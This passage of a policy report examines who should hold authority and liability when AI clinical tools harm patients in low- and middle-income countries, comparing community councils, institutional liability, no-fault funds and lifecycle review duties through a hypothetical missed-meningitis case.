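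Newer sources list more countries with general AI strategies. Apiko and Musoni name South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda as having a national AI strategy or policy, and also cite Senegal's strategy. Ghana now has one too, according to The Ghanaian Chronicle's *Ghana's AI Strategy Needs a Human Decision Ledger Before It Scales* (2026). *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence for Public Health Systems in Africa* reports that 34 of the 54 African countries have a public digital health strategy, though its assessors rated only nine of these as strong. It is unclear how many countries have a strategy specifically for health AI, and a strategy does not give a regulator the power to withdraw a tool.

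### Do companies go where oversight is weakest?

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing where to operate because the rules there are weaker. Xu argues that differences between national rules create the conditions for it, particularly with diagnostic AI in low- and middle-income countries. This is a reasonable inference about incentives, but showing that it happened in a particular case would require evidence that a stricter country had blocked the tool, or probably would have, and that the company went elsewhere for that reason.

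The deployments with the most evidence don't meet that test. Google's software had European certification before the Thai study, and Babylon ran services in richer countries as well as in Rwanda. A Kenyan company commissioned AI Consult for its own clinics, and the device regulator considered whether to review it before declining. OpenAI gained evidence from real Kenyan patients without that review, and a critic could fairly ask whether a hospital in a richer country would have been as willing to allow this. But the United States exempts some decision-support software from device regulation, so Kenya's regulation may not have been much looser.

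Developers know of this opportunity, and one in Mexico said openly that companies could simply deploy. The lack of documented cases is weak reassurance, because a country without a working regulator is also unlikely to record what companies do there. Two of the four cases Agyei examines, a sepsis warning system and an algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients, come from the United States, so strong regulators don't guarantee clear responsibility either.

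One argument against strict rules, especially those copied from richer countries, is that they can keep useful tools out. The Star predicts that Kenya's guideline will raise costs and lengthen waits, especially for small start-ups. A large American company can afford European certification and use it to enter South Africa, while a local team with a better tool for local patients may not be able to afford it. At the Accra summit, the Ghanaian minister Samuel Nartey George argued for regulating the harm AI could do without blocking low-risk experiments.

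Weak rules can keep tools out as well. In *From pilot to policy*, Joseph (2026) argues that when nobody has settled who is responsible for a mistake, policymakers hesitate to expand AI projects and clinicians are reluctant to use them. A clear rule that imposes a modest burden might therefore bring more AI into clinics than no rule.

The worst outcome would be a demanding approval process for tools that clinics buy and none for chatbots that staff use on their own. If a clinic in Limpopo couldn't get an approved LLM tool, its nurses would probably use a general-purpose one, without local instructions like Penda's or anyone reviewing the advice. SAHPRA would then have no product to suspend.

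## Proposals for assigning authority and liability

A device regulator can keep a bad product off the market, but it doesn't decide who is responsible when a product it allowed harms a patient. Doctors, lawyers, ethicists and international bodies have proposed ways to assign that responsibility. Most of the proposals would shift some power or some of the blame away from the health worker who sees the patient, but they differ on who should receive it.

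### Why a human reviewer may not be enough

In June 2026 Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* that human review of medical AI offers more reassurance than protection. According to HIFA's summary, they gave three reasons. AI can amplify existing inequities on an unprecedented scale. A single reviewer, whom the rules assume to be neutral, tends to miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Clinicians also work under constraints that leave them little chance to question the software.

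Giving clinicians more time would solve only the last of these problems. Tuberculosis software wrongly flags many people who have had the disease before, and a nurse looking at one X-ray at a time can't see that pattern. Finding it requires comparing hundreds of results, which is work for an institution.

The US FDA, the European Union and WHO recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks this asks too much of individual clinicians and wants policymakers to reduce their role in oversight, The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by other researchers, who would keep clinician review only if reviewers have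 the knowledge, time and power to intervene. A nurse working alone in a rural clinic often lacks these.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that clinicians treat AI as one input among several in their deliberations, that community-owned bodies have the power to suspend harmful systems, and that liability move from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

### AI as one voice among several

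Treating AI as one opinion among several, which Abulibdeh and colleagues call "co-reasoning", needs no new law. A clinic could ask its staff to record their own diagnosis before they see the software's, as Penda does, and to talk to a colleague when the two diagnoses differ. This would make it easier for health workers to disagree with the software, but it would take more staff time.

Deliberation could take a lot of time. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, discusses an article in *Lancet Primary Care* that describes a rural nurse who sees more than 70 patients a day. Two extra minutes of deliberation for each of 70 patients would add 2 hours and 20 minutes to her day. Deliberating over only the sickest tenth would add 14 minutes, but she would first have to recognise them.

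She may also have nobody to deliberate with. Ethiopia's call centre for community health workers comes closest to this remedy.

### Community councils that can stop a tool

In the journal *International Health*, Irfan and Sirvent ask whether affected communities should hold ethical authority over health AI, potentially through participatory councils. These councils would decide how evaluators measure a tool, what fairness requirements it must meet and whether a health service deploys it. Community members would also help lead design, trials and later monitoring.

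Some of these choices suit a council well. Chen and colleagues already want affected communities to help choose tuberculosis thresholds, and a council might also require that the software not miss a larger share of cases among people with HIV than among others.

The University of Cape Town's *Who Governs the Algorithm?* (2026), from its Ethics Lab, makes a broader case for democratic control. Software that decides which patient comes first contains a judgement about whose need matters most. At present a few private companies, which answer mainly to shareholders, make many of these judgements. The Ethics Lab argues that ordinary people are the most legitimate authors of decisions about their shared future, and sets four minimum requirements:

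- Patients and communities know when and how software affects their care.
- They can challenge its decisions before an institution with the power to act.
- Public health data used for training stays under public governance.
- Public purchases of AI face the same scrutiny as other major public decisions.

The essay's main example is Babyl's closure, but Rwanda's government had signed the agreement with the company. Public involvement was therefore not enough without the right contract terms.

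Brazilian law partly addresses how a community's representatives are chosen. Salzburg Global describes the country's municipal, state and national health councils, which activists fought for after two decades of dictatorship. Community members hold half the seats, alongside professionals and government representatives. The councils review health plans, monitor results and approve budgets, so they can refuse to fund a tool. But the quota doesn't determine which community members get the seats. People with spare time and good connections are more likely to come forward, while someone with HIV may not want to speak about it in public. A council on tuberculosis software would probably need to reserve seats for former patients.

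Cost is a smaller problem. If 12 members met monthly and each received $10 for a lost day's work, a council would cost $1,440 a year, plus travel, training and independent advice. A donor could easily afford this, but it would then be funding the body that is supposed to check its project.

A district council has no direct power over a foreign vendor, but it can bind the ministry or clinic that pays the vendor if the law or the contract gives the council's decisions effect. The contract could stop payments when the council suspends the tool and require the vendor to hand over its error reports. Strange and Davis, in *Participation is the medicine for AI healthcare*, want governments and insurers to use their purchasing power to require this kind of participation. They are trying to influence WHO's next digital health strategy, for 2028 to 2033. A single district buys too little to dictate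 terms, so a ministry or several countries together would have to negotiate. These contracts would not cover chatbots that patients find for themselves.

Suspending a tool can also hurt patients. If a council suspends the X-ray software in a screening van that has no radiologist, the screening stops too. But a council that meets monthly is too slow to deal with a fault that endangers children. A ministry could let a named clinician suspend the tool immediately and leave the council to decide whether to reinstate it.

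### Making institutions pay

A council can stop a tool from being used but can't compensate a patient who has already been harmed. WHO's 2021 guidance on AI for health, which ITU (2022), the United Nations telecommunications agency, also published, sets out the main options for compensation.

The guidance explains that doctors may use AI only to confirm what they already think if the law penalises them for following AI advice that proves wrong, but may let it challenge their assumptions if the law doesn't. Doctors may also face blame for ignoring good advice. *When Does NOT Using AI in LMIC Healthcare Become Unethical?* (Vota, 2025) cites an experiment in which participants were 23% more likely to find a radiologist legally liable for missing an abnormality that the AI had detected.

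Liability could also fall on hospitals. Many legal systems already hold them liable for mistakes by their staff and for failing to check a doctor's credentials before hiring. WHO's guidance raises the possibility of a similar duty to check an AI tool. A hospital would then be liable for choosing a tool carelessly, even if the nurse who used it had done nothing wrong. This fits the clinics in this report fairly well, because the institution chose the tool and can stop using it. But a small clinic has no way to test an LLM, so a ministry would have to check the tool for it.

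Developers are the hardest to hold liable. Even where strict product liability exists, courts may decide that software is a service rather than a product, or that the clinic used it in a way the developer never intended. In some countries a developer can also invoke the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a doctor's decision breaks the legal link between the product and the injury if the developer gave doctors adequate warnings. Human review can therefore protect the developer as well as the patient. If Indian courts accepted the doctrine, India's rule that a registered doctor must issue every prescription would provide such an intermediary.

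WHO went further in later guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. It distinguishes the developer that trains a model, the provider that builds a health product on it and the deployer, such as a ministry, that puts the product into use. WHO says governments should establish liability along this chain so that a victim can claim compensation even when it is hard to divide the blame. It suggests that governments consider strict liability for all three.

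It also describes a European proposal under which courts could presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm, unless the company proved otherwise. The European Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, but such a rule would help a family in Accra or Nairobi that can't inspect the program.

The same guidance addresses developers who say their general-purpose model isn't a medical product. A developer that doesn't want medical use can refuse to license the model for health products, block medical questions or attach clear warnings. If it does none of this, WHO holds that the developer has responsibilities nobody else can meet. South Africa's approach places most duties on whoever adapts the model, so WHO's would put more responsibility on the original developer.

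Liability has a weakness in poor countries, as WHO acknowledges. Where regulators are weak, a lawsuit may be the only protection against a faulty tool, but courts may be too slow or expensive for most patients, and a foreign developer may have no office in the country. A government could reduce the problem by making the local deployer liable first and requiring the supplier to reimburse it, with insurance or a deposit held in the country to secure the repayment. If the deployer is the health ministry, taxpayers bear the cost until the supplier pays.

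Suppliers might respond by leaving. WHO accepts that strict liability could discourage the use of more sophisticated AI, and a company that earns little in a country loses little by withdrawing. It might also forbid medical use in its terms while nurses keep using the product. But suppliers may face fewer claims than the error rate would suggest, since the Kenyan review found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of responses but no resulting harm to patients.

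Unclear rules also deter people from using health AI. Only 8% of the countries in a survey by WHO's European office had liability standards for health AI, and 86% called legal uncertainty the main barrier to adoption, according to Global Government Forum's *World Health Organization urges governments to clarify liability for AI in healthcare*. The survey suggests that the absence of rules isn't attracting many users, but it doesn't show that clear liability would attract companies, because the respondents were governments rather than suppliers.

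Clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* were also unsure whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator would be responsible for harm. Rich countries haven't settled the question either. The American Medical Association published its view on how to divide responsibility only in October 2026, according to *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026).

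Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, propose making everyone involved in an AI-assisted decision jointly accountable, partly to prevent scapegoating. This suits a hospital team trying to learn from a mistake, but a family could spend months going from one office to the next. Joint legal liability avoids this because the family can claim full compensation from any one of the parties, which must then recover the others' shares.

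### Compensation without blame

A no-fault scheme pays injured patients regardless of who was to blame. Some countries already have such schemes for rare vaccine injuries. New Zealand's government-funded scheme covers medical injuries in general, and patients give up the right to sue except in rare cases of reckless conduct. For AI, WHO's 2021 guidance suggests that developers could buy insurance or pay into a common fund, with a second fund for injuries that the insurance doesn't cover. The guidance recommended only that WHO study whether such schemes are suitable, and WHO's later guidance repeated the recommendation.

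This is probably the most useful of the proposals for a family without a lawyer, but its cost is hard to predict because nobody has measured how often such injuries occur. Suppose that clinics use a tool in 1 million visits a year, that 10 visits lead to an injury that qualifies, and that each family receives $5,000. The fund would need $50,000 a year, or 5 cents a visit, before administration. That is about 15 times what an LLM's answer cost in the Rwandan study, but small compared with the cost of a clinic visit. If 1,000 visits led to such an injury, the fund would cost $5 a visit, which many health ministries couldn't pay.

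A fund for AI injuries alone would also be unfair. It would compensate a child whom a nurse misdiagnosed on software's advice but not one whom she misdiagnosed on her own. The first child's family would still have to show that the software contributed to the injury, which is difficult when the child was already ill. New Zealand avoids both problems by covering medical injuries whatever their cause, but for a poor country this would be much more expensive than covering only AI injuries.

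No-fault payments give a careless supplier little reason to improve unless its contribution to the fund rises with the number of injuries. Someone would still have to investigate each case, or the fund would keep paying for the same mistake.

### Naming who must respond

Agyei's framework centers on investigation. For each stage of a tool's life, it identifies who is responsible, how monitoring works, who investigates incidents, who informs the patient and how the patient can seek redress. Agyei presents these duties as a proposal because the law doesn't yet impose all of them.

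*Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* (Liu, 2026) starts from a failure in American hospitals. Hundreds of them used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis. When outside researchers tested it at one academic hospital, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all patients in the hospital. The developer later replaced the model, but the study's publication had not obliged the developer or any hospital to respond by a certain date.

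Liu proposes that the rules for a tool specify who may raise a problem, who must respond, what reasons and evidence they must give, what events reopen a decision, and what the response can change, from one patient's record to the withdrawal of the tool. Three kinds of event would reopen a decision: a single serious case, such as a patient who goes into septic shock without an alert; a pattern, such as a rate of overridden advice above a preset limit; and a software update that could affect performance, even if nobody had complained. The person responsible would have to record the reasons for acting or not acting.

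Two other proposals would record who is responsible. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* recommends that nobody should authorise a tool until a document names who developed it, who tested it locally, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who may suspend it. An opinion article in The Ghanaian Chronicle proposes a "human decision ledger" that makes a person's responsibility visible whenever AI shapes an important decision. This ledger would cover individual cases rather than the tool as a whole. If it records only the last person to handle a case, it will mostly list nurses. It would also need to record the software version and who approved it.

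These duties cost less than compensation, but a ministry would still need staff to carry them out. The duties also depend on enforcement, because a company that ignores a deadline loses nothing unless the regulator can suspend its product or the ministry can withhold payment. Where staff are few, the minimum checks that Chen and colleagues suggest for tuberculosis software may be a realistic start.

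### The argument against delay

Safeguards take time to set up, and people die in the meantime. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* (2026) puts deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries at 8 million a year. Kenya has 240 radiologists and would need more than 5,000 to match the average for rich countries. The institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, argues that regulators examine the risks of a new tool closely but treat the existing system as if it were safe. Governments have a political reason to do the same, because voters notice harm from a new tool more readily than harm from leaving things alone.

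One proposal is for regulators to compare each tool with the care patients actually receive, apply lighter rules to low-risk tools and rely more on monitoring after approval. A tool that safely improves on existing care could go into use before developers have fully adapted it to local conditions. Regulators would gain discretion but stay independent of government. Patients would be exposed to any faults that a longer review would have found.

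Supporters of strict rules should also take seriously the institute's point that if health systems delay adopting AI, patients and clinicians will use consumer AI anyway, and institutions will lose the chance to influence how they use it.

Comparing AI with existing care is the right approach, but someone has to do it. A regulator with too few staff to assess a product before sale may also have too few to monitor it afterwards. The institute cites a sepsis tool in San Diego that cut in-hospital deaths by 17%, but the Epic model, also a sepsis tool, performed far worse than its developer had reported. A regulator therefore needs evidence about the particular product and the staff who will respond to it.

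Vota argues more bluntly that where the alternative is no care, withholding AI that outperforms what is available will soon be as indefensible as withholding any other life-saving treatment. He wants legal protection for practitioners who follow established AI-assisted protocols, and for those who override the AI for good reasons. That would be fair to the nurse, but unless someone else becomes liable in her place, the family would have no one to hold responsible. Chris Zielinski, a reader who replied to Vota, similarly objected that a patient can seek redress for a human error, but it is unclear what happens after an AI error.

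A later ICTworks article still holds that refusing to deploy AI does harm, but warns that "the urgency argument has been weaponized" to expand the use of tools that don't yet merit it. ICTworks wants a budget for training and supervision, a named safety role and liability arrangements that don't automatically blame the nurse. It suspects that most regulators in poorer countries can't enforce more than WHO's basic standards, so the organisations running projects would have to hold themselves to these terms.

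WHO is more cautious than the institute. In its guidance on large multimodal models, WHO asks governments to confine unapproved clinical tools to authorised trials. Strictly applied, this restriction would have prevented Penda's routine use of its tool in 2024. That use exposed patients to some bad advice, but it also produced some of the best evidence on the subject.

A country can approve AI tools quickly and still compensate the families they harm. Suppose that nurses working alone miss 30 of every 100 dangerously ill children. With a tool, they catch 15 of those 30, but its advice also leads them to send home 5 children whom they would otherwise have referred. The number missed falls to 20. A regulator who compares the tool with existing care should approve it, since delay would leave 10 more children in every 100 without the right referral. But the 5 families were still harmed by a tool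 that the ministry chose, and the benefit to other children is a good reason for the ministry to pay them.

### A hypothetical case of missed meningitis

In a hypothetical case, a health ministry pays a foreign company for a tool that advises nurses, which the company builds on another firm's LLM. In March the firm updates the model, and the tool begins to recommend hospital less often. Two nurses report worrying cases to the company's helpline staff, who take no action. In April a grandmother brings in a feverish three-year-old. The nurse, alone with 70 patients, doesn't record whether the child's neck is stiff. The tool suggests malaria, and the nurse gives malaria tablets. The child has meningitis and survives, but loses her hearing.

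| Arrangement | Who answers to the family | Who could have stopped the tool in March |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules in most of these countries | The nurse, before her council, and perhaps the ministry in court | The ministry or the company, if either had noticed |
| AI as one voice | The nurse and any colleague she consulted | Nobody new |
| Community council | The nurse for the treatment, and the council for keeping the tool | The council, if the two reports had reached it |
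| Institutional liability | The ministry, which can then claim from the company | The ministry, with a financial reason to check |
| No-fault fund | The fund pays, and nobody has to accept blame | Nobody new |
| Lifecycle duties | The named people at the ministry and the company, by a deadline | The person named to review updates |
| Regulation by comparative risk | The regulator explains its approval, and the nurse answers as now | The regulator, if monitoring showed worse results than before the tool |

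Only the lifecycle duties would have triggered a review when the tool was updated, before the child fell ill. The no-fault fund would pay for a hearing aid, which the lifecycle duties would not cover, but it would leave the tool in use. A ministry that wanted both review and compensation would have to combine the two proposals, and could finance the fund through its contract with the company.

The nurse would bear some blame under any of these arrangements because she should have checked the child's neck, and her council could reasonably tell her so. But, as in India, nobody would have a clear duty to explain why she had so many patients.

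The family also needs to know that software was involved because, as WHO points out, liability rules can't help a patient who doesn't know this. Penda's patients never saw the tool's advice. The ministry could require the clinic to record the software's involvement on the child's treatment card. If the nurse had asked a chatbot on her own phone, there would be no contract, no update review and no note on the card, and she would have good reason not to mention it.
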